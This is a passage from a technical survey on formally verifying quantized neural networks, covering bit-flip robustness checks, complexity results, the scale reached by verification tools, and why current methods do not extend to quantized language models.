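The first test used 8-bit versions of 45 ACAS Xu networks. It covered the 55 combinations of network and property that held without faults, each with up to 1, 2 and 4 flipped bits. Of these 165 tasks, BFAVerifier proved that the property still held in 14, found a successful attack in 133 and timed out after an hour on 18. Yet for every property, the first stage had proved at least 98% of the parameters safe on average. A few sensitive parameters were enough to break most of the guarantees, so protecting only those could be worthwhile.

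The other tests used digit classifiers with 4-bit and 8-bit parameters. BFAVerifier reached a verdict in all 2,160 tasks on the smaller networks. Zhang and colleagues write that it verified the absence of attacks in all of them, but in the 120 tasks with 8-bit parameters, one flipped bit and no change to the image, it proved the absence of attacks in 51 and found an attack in the other 69.

Networks with three or five hidden layers of 100 neurons did much better. Of 720 tasks, BFAVerifier proved 612, found an attack in 20 and timed out on 88, always with the largest permitted change to the image. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger networks resist bit flips better. Size can't fully explain this, because in the 120 tasks above, the network with five layers of 30 neurons withstood every attack while the one with five layers of 50 failed on all 20 images. With 512 or more neurons per layer,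 BFAVerifier could not finish within an hour.

In these networks, only the parameters are quantized, and the device computes in floating point. BFAVerifier's first stage allows for floating-point rounding, but its second relies on Gurobi, which solves to within numerical tolerances. BFAVerifier is therefore complete for the network in real arithmetic, but not bit-precise. It would need new rules for a device that also rounds activations. It also covers faults in only one parameter at a time. The network with 52,460 parameters has about 1.4 billion pairs of parameters, and Zhang and colleagues leave handling so many to future work.

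## How hard the problem is and how large the verified networks have been

Excluding binarized networks, exact methods have proved robustness for quantized networks with up to about 670,000 parameters, while verifiers for real-valued networks handle millions. The quantized problem may be harder in principle, which complexity theory can test, or its tools may be less developed.

### Three complexity classes

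A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that the certificate and the checking time may be exponentially large. Each class contains the one before it. NEXPTIME is provably larger than NP, and most researchers believe PSPACE is also larger than NP. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

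Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for real-valued ReLU networks and linear properties. The certificate is a list of which ReLUs are on. Once these are fixed, the whole network is linear, and a linear program can quickly determine whether any input produces that pattern and violates the property.

The proof of hardness turns a logical formula into a network, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The formula consists of clauses, each requiring at least one of three variables or negated variables to be true. The network computes "not $x$" as $1-x$. If $s$ is the sum of a clause's three terms, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$ is 1 when at least one of them is true and 0 otherwise. With $n$ clauses, subtracting $n-1$ from the sum of their results and applying a ReLU gives 1 only if every clause is true. The network also has to reject inputs strictly between 0 and 1,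 for which

$$\tfrac12 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12)$$

works, because it is 0 at both ends and positive in between. (The version printed in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* gives 1/2 at $x=0$, apparently a misprint.)

All constants in this construction fit into a low-precision format, so verifying quantized networks is NP-hard too. If the weights are already in the finite format, the problem is also in NP, and the counterexample itself serves as an even simpler certificate.

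### A truth table inside one number

Henzinger and colleagues proved that verification becomes PSPACE-hard when the property can be a bit-vector formula built from equality and bitwise "and", "or" and "not". Deciding whether statements such as "for every $x$ there is a $y$ that differs from $x$" are true, where each variable is 0 or 1, is PSPACE-complete. Their proof translates each such statement into a network query by storing a truth table in one number.

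In this example $x$ has two possible values, so every number gets two bits, one for $x=0$ and one for $x=1$. The variable $x$ becomes 01. The number for $y$ lists the value chosen in each case, so it must be 10. The bitwise difference of 01 and 10 is 11, which means the two variables differ in both cases. The statement is true if some input produces 11, and the input 10 does.

Reversing the order gives "there is a $y$ that differs from every $x$". Here $y$ has to be chosen before $x$ is known, so its table has a single entry. The network copies that entry into both positions, so the only options are 00 and 11. Their differences from 01 are 01 and 10, never 11, so the statement is false.

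The network builds these patterns with shifts and additions. Shifting 11 right by one position gives 01, shifting it by two gives 00, and subtracting the second from the first gives 01, the pattern for $x$. If $u$ "for every" variables come before the current one, the shifts must be $2^u$ and $2^{u+1}$ positions. (The published appendix has $2^{2u}$ for the second, which would give 00 in this example.) The network copies a block of bits by adding a shifted version of it. The starting row of ones is too long to write into the property, so the property requires the first bit to be 1 and every 1 to be followed by another 1.

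With $k$ "for every" variables, each number needs $2^k$ bits, or about a billion bits when $k = 30$. The query is still short because it contains the width written in binary, and $2^{30}$ has only 31 binary digits.

### What the jump to PSPACE depends on

Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, classify the problem by the property language and by how the query describes the arithmetic:

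| Arithmetic | Linear property | Bit-vector property |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rational numbers | NP-complete | – |
| Weights already in the finite format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Width stated in binary, fixed point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Width stated in binary, floating point with constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Width stated in binary, any floating point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

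Stating the bit width compactly is realistic when someone imports a network and specifies how many bits to run it at, but a network already on a device has its weights stored bit by bit.

The proof that the fixed-point problem is in PSPACE uses an automaton that reads the inputs and outputs one bit at a time, starting with the lowest. It stores only its position, the carries, the rounding and which ReLUs are on, so it never has to store a billion-bit number in full. Floating-point addition must first align numbers with different exponents. If the exponents can be very large, the automaton may have to store exponentially many bits, and the proof no longer works.

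Henzinger and colleagues attribute the extra hardness to the quantized network, because satisfiability of the property formulas alone is in NP. They say this hardness partly explains why verifiers handle smaller quantized networks than real-valued ones. Alsmann and colleagues, in their introduction, attribute it to the richer property language. The results in Alsmann and colleagues' own table contradict both explanations. The problem stays in NP when the weights are already in the finite format, even though the network is quantized and the property may be a bit-vector formula. It also stays in NP when the property is linear, even if the width is written in binary in the query. The extra hardness requires both a rich property language and a compactly written width.

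The result for linear properties with a compact width is less secure than the rest, because its proof assumes that a short counterexample always exists. Suppose the format has a billion fractional bits and the property requires an input equal to 1/3, rounded to that format. The only such input has about a billion significant bits, too many to list in a short certificate. A certificate could perhaps describe the number instead, but the proof doesn't show how. The hardness proof also needs adapting, because it shifts numbers by up to $2^k$ positions, and in the newer paper's definition such a shift would be a weight that takes exponentially long to write down.

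Neither problem affects ordinary devices. An 8-bit number can hold a truth table over only three variables, and a 32-bit accumulator can hold one over only five. The PSPACE result therefore doesn't explain why solvers are slow at 8 bits.

Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound tools for quantized networks are feasible without asymptotic overhead. That is true of the complexity class, but one NP-complete problem can be enormously harder to solve in practice than another. The 890-neuron digit classifier from the bit-vector experiments has 96 hidden neurons. Its real-valued version has at most $2^{96}$ on-off patterns, and each pattern leaves only a linear program to solve. In the quantized version, each pattern leaves an integer problem over 784 pixels. Even if each pixel can change by only 1, there are up to $3^{784}$ inputs, or about $2^{1243}$. Solvers avoid checking nearly all of these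 individually, but they still have far more possibilities to rule out than in the real-valued version.

Verification time also increases with bit width. Giacobbe and colleagues' median time on this classifier rose about thirtyfold between 6 and 10 bits, and Henzinger and colleagues cite the same group's finding that dropping the lowest bit of every variable halves the time on average.

### Graph networks

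For graph neural networks, the problem can fall outside NP even with linear properties and ordinary widths. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard, 2025) gives the example of verifying that a bot-detection network for a social network assigns a bot score of at least 0.6 to every account sending at least 100 messages per minute, whatever the rest of the graph looks like.

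A counterexample is now an entire graph, which can be exponentially large. If every node takes input from four neighbors and the network has ten layers, the part of the graph that influences one node can be a tree of about 1.4 million nodes. The algorithm can examine such a tree one branch at a time, so it needs little memory.

Chernobrovkin and colleagues add a global readout, a sum over all nodes that feeds into every node's result. Finding a counterexample is then NEXPTIME-complete, probably because branches that contribute to the same total can't be checked separately. Limiting the number of nodes lowers the complexity to NP. The problem is still hard in practice, since ESBMC was already slow on graphs with two nodes.

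Quantization makes this problem easier in theory. According to *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (2025), the corresponding problem for ReLU graph networks with unlimited precision is NEXPTIME-complete on directed graphs and undecidable on undirected ones, so no algorithm can solve every undirected case.

### Sizes reached since 2020

The next table gives one of the most demanding published settings for each approach. The networks classify handwritten digits unless otherwise noted, and the permitted change is measured in brightness levels out of 255.

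| Method | Hidden layers | Parameters | Bits | Permitted change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-vectors, 2020 (Giacobbe and colleagues) | 64 and 32 | 52,650 | 10 | 1 or 2 | Median of 9 hours per image |
| Bit-vectors with reductions, 2020 (Henzinger and colleagues) | 64 and 32 | 52,650 | 6 | 4 | 54 of 97 images decided |
| SAT, 2020 (Jia and Rinard) | Convolutional, color photographs | – | 1 | 8 | 22.6% of images proved robust |
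| Integer program, 2022 (QVIP) | 100 | 79,510 | 8 | 30 | 62.1% of tasks decided |
| Bounds and integer program, 2023 (EQV) | Two of 512 | 669,706 | 8 | 4 | 88 of 100 images proved robust |
| Symbolic error bounds, 2022 (QEBVerif) | Four of 1,024 | 3.96 million | 8 | 3 | 27 of 150 bounds proved |
| Agreement thresholds, 2025 (CoMPAQt) | Two of 50, or convolutional | 42,310 (first network) | 12 | Any input | Class guaranteed on 87–95% of test images |
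| Zonotope error bounds, 2026 (Debbas and colleagues) | Six of 50, aircraft control | 13,305 | 6–10 | 3 (input steps) | Average interval width of 1.4 |

These rows are not a ranking, because the networks differ in training as well as size. A change of 30 can be easier to verify on a very robust network than a change of 4 on a fragile one. QEBVerif's network is the largest with more than one bit, but its method is incomplete and bounds the quantized network's difference from the original instead of proving robustness. Since 2023, researchers seem to have extended the range of questions more than the size of the networks.

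### Why rounding weakens linear bounds

The fastest verifiers for real-valued networks enclose each neuron between linear functions and pass these bounds through the network. A ReLU that is on over the whole input region adds no error, but a quantized neuron still does because it rounds, and its linear bounds have to allow for up to half a quantization step in either direction.

These allowances add up. Suppose 100 such neurons feed into another through weights of 0.1 or −0.1. The bound must cover the case where all the rounding errors push in the same direction, for a total error of up to 5 steps. If the errors behave like independent random numbers, the typical total is only about 0.3 steps. At 8 bits, 5 steps are 2% of the range, but at 4 bits they are a third of it. This is consistent with QEBVerif's very loose symbolic bounds on the 4-bit aircraft network.

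Enclosing each neuron more tightly would hardly help. Debbas and colleagues, whose strips are already as narrow as possible, also tested a version with extra constraints that describe each neuron as tightly as any convex shape can. The extra constraints changed the final intervals by less than 0.6%, and the version without them ran 35% to 46% faster. Most of the looseness therefore probably comes from treating neurons separately.

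Splitting a neuron into cases also helps less than in a real-valued network, because an 8-bit neuron can have 256 constant pieces instead of two linear ones. Henzinger and colleagues say this is why linear programming, which works well for real-valued networks, becomes extremely inefficient for quantized ones.

Quantization does help a verifier in two ways. Clamping limits how wide a neuron's bounds can get. Rounding can also make a neuron constant, so that it passes on no uncertainty. This happens when all the neuron's possible values round to the same integer, as values between 2.6 and 3.4 all round to 3. It is most common when the input region is small or the quantization steps are coarse.

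### Comparison with VNN-COMP 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the field's annual contest in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The contest runs all tools on rented machines of equal cost. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them correctly, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

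The largest network, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. But only 18 queries involve it, and some of those allow just one pixel to change, so the results are weak evidence of ordinary robustness. Another 400 queries involve image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, each with a limit of 100 seconds. Since α,β-CROWN left only 209 queries unsolved in the whole track, it must have solved at least 191 of these. The benchmark's designers had already removed images that a simple bound method could verify. EQV's largest network has about a fifth as many parameters as these classifiers, and its result in the table above took up to 30 minutes per image.

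Real-valued verification can also run out of time. In tests on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, α,β-CROWN timed out on 5% of 60,000 queries, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. On one of the classifiers, it timed out on 14% of queries.

The comparison also makes the real-valued tools look better than they are, because many of them reason about exact arithmetic that no device performs. The organizers run each counterexample in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes networks in floating point. In earlier years, they accepted counterexamples that broke a constraint slightly, so a proof and a counterexample for the same query could in principle both count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy its constraints exactly. If its output misses a constraint by up to 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points but no longer counts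 as evidence against another tool's proof. Integer networks don't need such a tolerance, because every device that follows the same definition computes the same integers.

The competition has one benchmark that is clearly quantized, which consists of three binarized networks that recognize traffic signs. The networks have 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, and two of them also contain some real-valued parameters. The benchmark's 45 queries combine three images per network with brightness changes of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, and each query has a time limit of 480 seconds. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe contains an 8-bit integer network, so the competition provides no neutral comparison of tools for such networks. The file format is no longer an obstacle, because every benchmark in the main track now has a version in VNN-LIB 2.0, which can declare integer types.

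Part of the gap in size may reflect how much work has gone into each kind of tool. Thirteen tools competed in 2026, and most of the leading ones use graphics processors to compute bounds, while exact methods for quantized networks mostly rely on general-purpose solvers. Such work is also taking less effort. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was written in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code and reached 97% of the winner's score with no incorrect results.

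### Choosing a method

The limits in this table are rough, since robustness, depth and the size of the input region matter as much as the number of parameters.

| Property | Method to try first | Rough limit so far |
|---|---|---|
| Anything, if there are few possible inputs | Run every input | About a trillion inputs on a tiny network |
| Local robustness at 4 to 8 bits | Gradient search, then bounds, then an integer program | 670,000 parameters |
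| Individual bits, shifts or overflow | Bit-vector formula | 50,000 parameters |
| Robustness of a binarized network | SAT solver that handles counts directly | Convolutional networks for small photographs |
| Share of inputs that fail | Random sampling, or model counting if failures are very rare | 50,000 one-bit parameters for counting |
| Size of the change caused by quantization | Difference bounds, then a mixed-integer program | 4 million parameters for the bounds, with small input changes |
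| Same class as the original on every input | Thresholds with a more precise network as backup | Two hidden layers of 50 |
| Behavior of the C code itself | Software model checker | Small networks |

Counting the possible inputs first can help in choosing a solver. The aircraft networks have five inputs. If each can vary by up to 3 integer steps in either direction, there are $7^5 = 16{,}807$ combinations. At a change of 26, the largest that Debbas and colleagues tested, there are about 418 million, and a computer can still check every one to find the exact error. With 8-bit inputs, there are $2^{40}$ possible combinations in total, or about 1.1 trillion. Each takes roughly 13,000 multiplications to check, so a graphics processor could probably check them all within hours.

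How a property measures distance also affects the choice. Kim and Luedtke note that their integer programs for binarized networks stay linear if the property limits the largest change or the sum of all changes. A limit on Euclidean distance makes them quadratic, so the optimizer has to support quadratic constraints.

If a query is still too hard, shrinking the input region is the easiest thing to try, though the proof then covers fewer inputs. A team that can retrain the network can gain more by making it easier to verify, as Jia and Rinard did with their binarized networks.

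## Why current methods do not reach quantized language models

Almost all the networks discussed so far take a fixed number of inputs and multiply them only by constants, whereas a language model takes text of varying length and multiplies computed values by each other. A language model is also thousands of times larger, and the server that runs it may compute a different function from one run to the next.

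### How a transformer computes the next token

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, several attention heads gather information for each token from the tokens before it. A head computes three short vectors from every token, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies the current token's query by each key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score. The softmax function turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs the average of the values with these weights. For example, with a query of 2, keys of 1 and 0, and values of 10 and 0, the scores are 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 8.8. The layer adds the heads' outputs to the token's vector,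 passes the result through a small feed-forward network and adds that output too. It normalizes the vector, or rescales it to a standard size, before the attention heads and again before the feed-forward network. After the last layer, the model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. In the simplest setting, called greedy decoding, it outputs the token with the highest score.

### Size

Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from 2024, has 64 layers with 27,648 feed-forward neurons each, or about 1.77 million in total. That is about 2,000 times as many as in the 890-neuron digit classifier that Giacobbe and colleagues verified in 2020. The model evaluates every neuron once per token, so a prompt of 4,096 tokens requires about 7.2 billion neuron evaluations.

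*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) defines an exact integer version of this model. Recording every step of one run on 16,384 tokens takes about 600 billion numbers. A verification formula that encoded every step would need a similar number of variables, and the solver would have to cover many texts at once instead of one.

Fast methods that only compute bounds run out of memory much earlier. Standard implementations keep all the weights and linear bound coefficients on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, tested a real-valued network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. Its first weight matrix takes about 4 GB, but bounding the output for 2,048 inputs at once took 27 GB. Splitting the computation between two processors halved this figure, but the same split made the bounds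 much looser in deeper networks. Splitting only the stored weights left the bounds unchanged but lowered peak memory by just 34% to 39%. The weights of Qwen2.5-32B alone would take about 130 GB in the same 32-bit format.

### Products of two variables

In an ordinary layer, one factor of every product is a known weight, as in $9x_1 - 20x_2$. In an attention score, the query and the key both depend on the text, so the product is no longer linear. A verifier that works with linear bounds has to enclose it between planes. If $q$ lies between $q_L$ and $q_U$, and $k$ between $k_L$ and $k_U$, two upper bounds are

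$$qk \le k_U\,q + q_L\,k - q_L k_U, \qquad qk \le k_L\,q + q_U\,k - q_U k_L.$$

If both numbers range from 0 to 4, these bounds are $4q$ and $4k$. At $q = k = 2$ the product is 4, but both planes give 8, and the matching lower planes give 0. At $q = 1$ and $k = 3$ the product is 3, and the planes give 4 and 12, so the better plane depends on the point. Earlier verifiers always used the same one. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) mixes the two planes and searches for the mixture that gives the best final bound. On six-layer transformers, this method verified input changes up to 3.6 times as large as before but took about 85 times as long.

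Exact encodings can still express these products. A bit-vector formula needs a full multiplier for each one. An integer program can write one factor in binary and add constraints for every digit, which takes about eight extra variables per product of 8-bit numbers. The difficulty is the number of products. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. For each pair of tokens, a head multiplies 64 pairs of numbers to get the score and another 64 to weight the value. A text of 100 tokens therefore requires about 93 million products of two variables. In Qwen's models and many others, the feed-forward layers also multiply computed values by each other.

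*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that these products make even one head hard to verify. Finding the largest possible output of a head is NP-hard with only two tokens if their vectors can vary within boxes. Once the permitted changes can move the scores by a constant amount, even a good approximation is hard to compute. If the query is fixed, computing the exact worst case takes polynomial time, even with the softmax. This is of limited help in a complete model, because from the second layer on, the query usually changes whenever an earlier token changes.

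The softmax itself appears manageable in real arithmetic. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) computes exact bounds on the softmax step from the ranges of the scores. In one test on small attention blocks, it certified 62.5% of cases in under a tenth of a second each, while a branch-and-bound verifier with a 600-second limit certified 50%.

### Softmax, normalization and smooth activations

The softmax is also a problem for a bit-precise proof because it contains an exponential, which no device computes exactly. Normalization requires a square root and a division, and many feed-forward layers use smooth activation functions instead of the ReLU. Karim (2026) points out in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* that the mathematical libraries of different platforms round such functions differently. A definition of the arithmetic therefore has to include the code that computes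 the exponential.

Integer designs replace this code with a table. *IntAttention* (2025) multiplies queries and keys as 8-bit integers and adds the products in a 32-bit accumulator. Its softmax subtracts the highest score from every score, truncates each difference to a table index and looks up the exponential there. If the table stores the exponential of 0 as 255, the exponential of −2 becomes 34.5, which is stored as 34 or 35 depending on the rounding rule. In the example with scores 2 and 0, the second token therefore gets a weight of 11.8% or 12.1%, compared with 11.9% in exact arithmetic.

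Two programs can use the same table and still compute different functions. Fast attention code reads the keys in a single pass, so it does not know the highest score until the end. It subtracts the highest score so far and corrects the result later, which in exact arithmetic gives the same result as finding the highest score first. *Pretraining Transformers with Quantized Softmax in Attention* (2026) notes that with a table the two methods compute different functions, because they measure positions in the table from different numbers.

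Researchers who verify real-valued transformers often simplify the normalization. Most of Liu and colleagues' test models leave out the division by the standard deviation. The transformers in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) have few layers and heads, and they use batch normalization, whose constants are fixed after training. A deployed language model recomputes its normalization for every token.

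### Mixed arithmetic and shared scales

Many compressed language models store their weights in 4 bits but compute in 16-bit floating point. OpenAI used one 4-bit format, MXFP4, for most of the weights in its open-weight gpt-oss models of August 2025. MXFP4 stores each weight as 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6, and each block of 32 weights shares a power-of-two scale. With a scale of 1/16, a weight of 0.15 is divided by the scale to get 2.4, then rounded to 2, which represents 2/16, or 0.125.

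The 4-bit weights add little difficulty to verification. A 16-bit floating-point format can normally represent each weight exactly, and its product with a 16-bit activation normally fits in a 32-bit floating-point number without rounding. Rounding occurs when the processor adds thousands of these products and stores the sum in 16 bits. The integer encodings do not cover such sums, and the software verifiers that do model floating-point arithmetic decided few of Manino and colleagues' small test programs.

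Schemes that also quantize the activations often choose the scale while the model runs. *IntAttention* divides the largest absolute value in a group of numbers by 127 and uses the result as the scale for the whole group. If the largest value is 12.7, the scale is 0.1 and the number 3 becomes 30, but if the largest value is 25.4, the scale is 0.2 and 3 becomes 15. The scales were constants in the encodings for PyTorch networks, whereas here the formula has to divide one variable by another before rounding. Conventional 8-bit attention also keeps the softmax in floating point, so a single layer may convert numbers from integers to floating point and back.

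### A function that depends on other users

Verifying a network requires a fixed function, but a language model on a server may not compute one, even with greedy decoding. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports that Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

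Traffic from other users can change how a language model's calculations are rounded. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch determines how the program splits long sums among the processor cores. A different split can change the order of the additions, which affects the rounding. Thinking Machines rejects the common explanation that parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order, at least for ordinary inference, because running the same batch again gives exactly the same result. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change the answers.

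A proof about such a server has to cover every order of addition that can occur, unless the operator fixes the order. Thinking Machines fixed it with programs that add in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. The result may still differ on another processor or software version, so the proof would have to specify both.

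### Generated tokens become inputs

A language model adds each token it outputs to its input and runs again. A property of a 200-token answer therefore covers 200 runs, and the formula needs a copy of the network for each. The verifier also has to follow every possible continuation. If two tokens remain possible at every step, there are about a million possible texts after 20 steps.

For the same reason, a small quantization error can change a whole answer. By the margin rule described for classifiers, the change can start only at a token whose lead over the next-best one is small. In Karim's test of a small Qwen model on 512 tokens, converting the computation to integers changed the preferred token at 3 positions, all near-ties. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B uses fewer bits, and its preferred token matches the original's at only 86.3% of positions in a collection of Wikipedia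 articles. If the mismatches were independent, only about 5% of 20-token answers would match the original model's. The true share is probably higher, since a model's own answers tend to be more predictable than Wikipedia text.

Answers can differ in wording without being worse. Solberg's integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Requiring identical text may therefore be stricter than users need, but a weaker requirement has to be written as a formula before it can be verified.

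### Properties of text

A slightly changed image of a digit still shows the same digit, so local robustness is a sensible property for an image classifier. Text has no equally small changes, so verifiers usually change the numbers in a token's vector instead, although most nearby vectors correspond to no token. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) let these numbers change by up to 0.002. They estimate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the change needed to reach the nearest other token. A proof for changes this small covers no other prompt that a user could type.

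Listing the permitted texts can avoid this. Ataei computes the exact worst case over listed token substitutions, though only for a single head. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. But a list can't cover all short texts, because GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{47}$ texts of 10 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that a proof about so many texts is practical only if a short rule describes them, such as a pattern that every permitted text must match.

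The condition on the output is often harder to write than the one on the input. It is easy to write a formula stating that the next token is never on a given list, but nobody has a formula for whether an answer contains dangerous advice. A team could train a second network to classify the answers and include it in the query, but the proof would then depend on that network's accuracy, and the verifier would have two language models to analyze.

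### Complexity for transformers

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study how hard such questions are in principle. An encoder is a transformer that reads a whole text and returns a verdict, and they ask whether any text at all makes it accept. For example, an encoder that checks data files should never accept a file in which a key lacks a permitted value. The answer depends on the arithmetic and on the length of the texts:

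| Restriction | Complexity |
|---|---|
| None | Undecidable |
| Number of bits grows with the logarithm of the text's length | Undecidable |
| Maximum length $n$, counted as an input of size $n$ | NP-complete |
| Maximum length written as a binary number | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Fixed-width arithmetic, position codes that repeat | In NEXPTIME |
| Fixed-width arithmetic, any position codes | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |

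The proof of undecidability uses a tiling puzzle. Given some types of tile, rules for which types may lie next to each other, and the types of the first and last tile, the puzzle is to decide whether tiles can fill a triangle of some size, with one tile in the first row, two in the second, and so on. No algorithm can do this for every set of rules. Sälzer and colleagues build an encoder that treats its input text as such a triangle, written row by row. It computes each tile's row and column from the position codes, and its attention heads then compare every tile with the next one in its row and with the one in the same column of the next row. The encoder accepts a text only if all the rules hold, so an algorithm that could decide whether it accepts at least one text would also solve the puzzle.

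Fixed-width arithmetic makes it decidable whether an encoder accepts at least one text, because an attention head can distinguish only a limited number of cases. If the position codes repeat, a long enough text contains a stretch that one can delete without changing whether the encoder accepts the text. An encoder that accepts some text therefore accepts one of at most exponential length, so an algorithm only has to search up to that length.

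Real language models have a maximum text length, so undecidability is not what stops verifiers in practice. With the length limit written in unary, the problem is NP-complete, as *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* shows for feed-forward networks at fixed precision. In practice, the two problems differ in the size of their formulas. The hardness results also apply less directly to language models than the table suggests. They assume that an attention head gives all its weight to the highest-scoring tokens, and whether they hold for softmax is an open question. The heads in the tile construction also attend to later tokens, which a language model's heads can't do, though reversing the comparisons would probably fix this.

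### The largest transformers verified so far

The most ambitious results all concern transformers in real arithmetic:

| Work | Model | What may change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Encoders with up to 6 layers of width 512, and the 4-layer TinyBERT | The vector of one word | Sentiment of a sentence stays the same |
| Ataei | Single heads of GPT-2 small | The vectors that the head reads | Bounds on the head's output |
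| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | All token vectors, by up to 0.002 | Next token certified on 20 of 50 inputs |
| *Towards Verifiable Transformers* | GPT-2 with one mechanism replaced by a short program | Choice among 1,280 prompts | The mechanism's behavior on those prompts |

Zhang and colleagues have come closest to verifying a complete language model. They verified that the chosen token stayed first among the 20 likeliest tokens for 45 of the 50 inputs. When they included the other 50,237 tokens, they could verify this for only 20 inputs, because their bound for those tokens is crude. The inputs were apparently only 8 tokens long.

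These certificates are also weaker than proofs. The method replaces a stack of layers with a linear approximation and needs a bound on the resulting error. A proved bound exists but is too loose to be useful, so the method estimates the error from samples and doubles that estimate. In 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model, an attack never found a violation of a certificate. This is good evidence that the doubled estimate is usually large enough, but sampling can miss the worst case. Running time also rises steeply with model size. Analyzing attention in the second layer took about 22 seconds per input on GPT-2 small and 45 minutes on the version with 355 million parameters.

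No one seems to have published a bit-precise proof of robustness for a quantized transformer of any size.

### Integer-only transformers

Some of these obstacles disappear if the model uses only integers. I-BERT (2021) replaced the exponential and the smooth activation function in an encoder with polynomials computed in integer arithmetic. I-LLM later extended integer-only inference to large language models. The loss of accuracy can be small. *TR-PTQ* (2026) reports that an 8-bit softmax lowered accuracy by less than 1% on vision tasks and by less than 4% on a set of language tasks.

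Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B goes further by specifying every step, including the random choices during sampling. Matrix products take 8-bit inputs, activations between them have 24 bits, and tables replace the nonlinear functions. The scales are powers of two. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, is 8.3% higher than the original's, and Solberg attributes about a third of this gap to the 8-bit queries and keys.

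Karim has run GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 107 billion parameters, entirely in integers. Three machines sharing the work produced exactly the same output as one machine. Karim notes that this requires the program to fix every other detail of the arithmetic as well as remove floating point. The integer weights take up 427 GB, about twice as much as 16-bit weights would.

An integer-only model gives a verifier a fixed function and an exact description of its softmax and normalization. The verifier must still handle the number of neurons, the products of two variables and the repeated runs, and useful properties are still hard to state. A proof would apply only to the integer version, so the operator would have to serve that version to users. A more realistic first target is a transformer with a few thousand parameters and very short inputs. A bit-vector formula can express the model's 8-bit products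 and table lookups exactly.

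## What can be certified about a compressed language model

No current method can prove that a compressed language model behaves like its original on every prompt. Weaker guarantees are available, and several of them work for models with tens of billions of parameters:

| Guarantee | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | A limit on how often two models disagree on similar prompts | Prompts that someone chooses, or of a kind not tested |
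| Error bound for a quantization algorithm | A limit on one layer's error, usually on sample data | The error of the whole model |
| Speculative decoding | The original's output distribution, up to rounding | Whether the original is safe |
| Proof of execution | Which model produced an answer | Whether the answer is correct or safe |
| Formal proof | Accuracy on all inputs of a tiny task | Models of practical size |

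### Testing on random prompts

Suppose a team draws 3,000 prompts independently from the requests it expects, and the compressed model makes the same decision as the original on all of them. If the true rate of disagreement were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no disagreements would be $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%. The team can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1%. In general, zero disagreements in $n$ prompts give a 95% upper limit of $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$.

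The limit on the disagreement rate applies only to prompts from the same source as the test prompts, whatever the model's size or arithmetic. Tests on English prompts don't limit the rate for users who write in Thai. If one prompt in a million triggers a harmful response, a test of 3,000 random prompts has a 99.7% chance of missing it, but an attacker who knows the prompt can use it every time. Even on ordinary traffic, a rate of 0.1% allows 1,000 disagreements per million requests.

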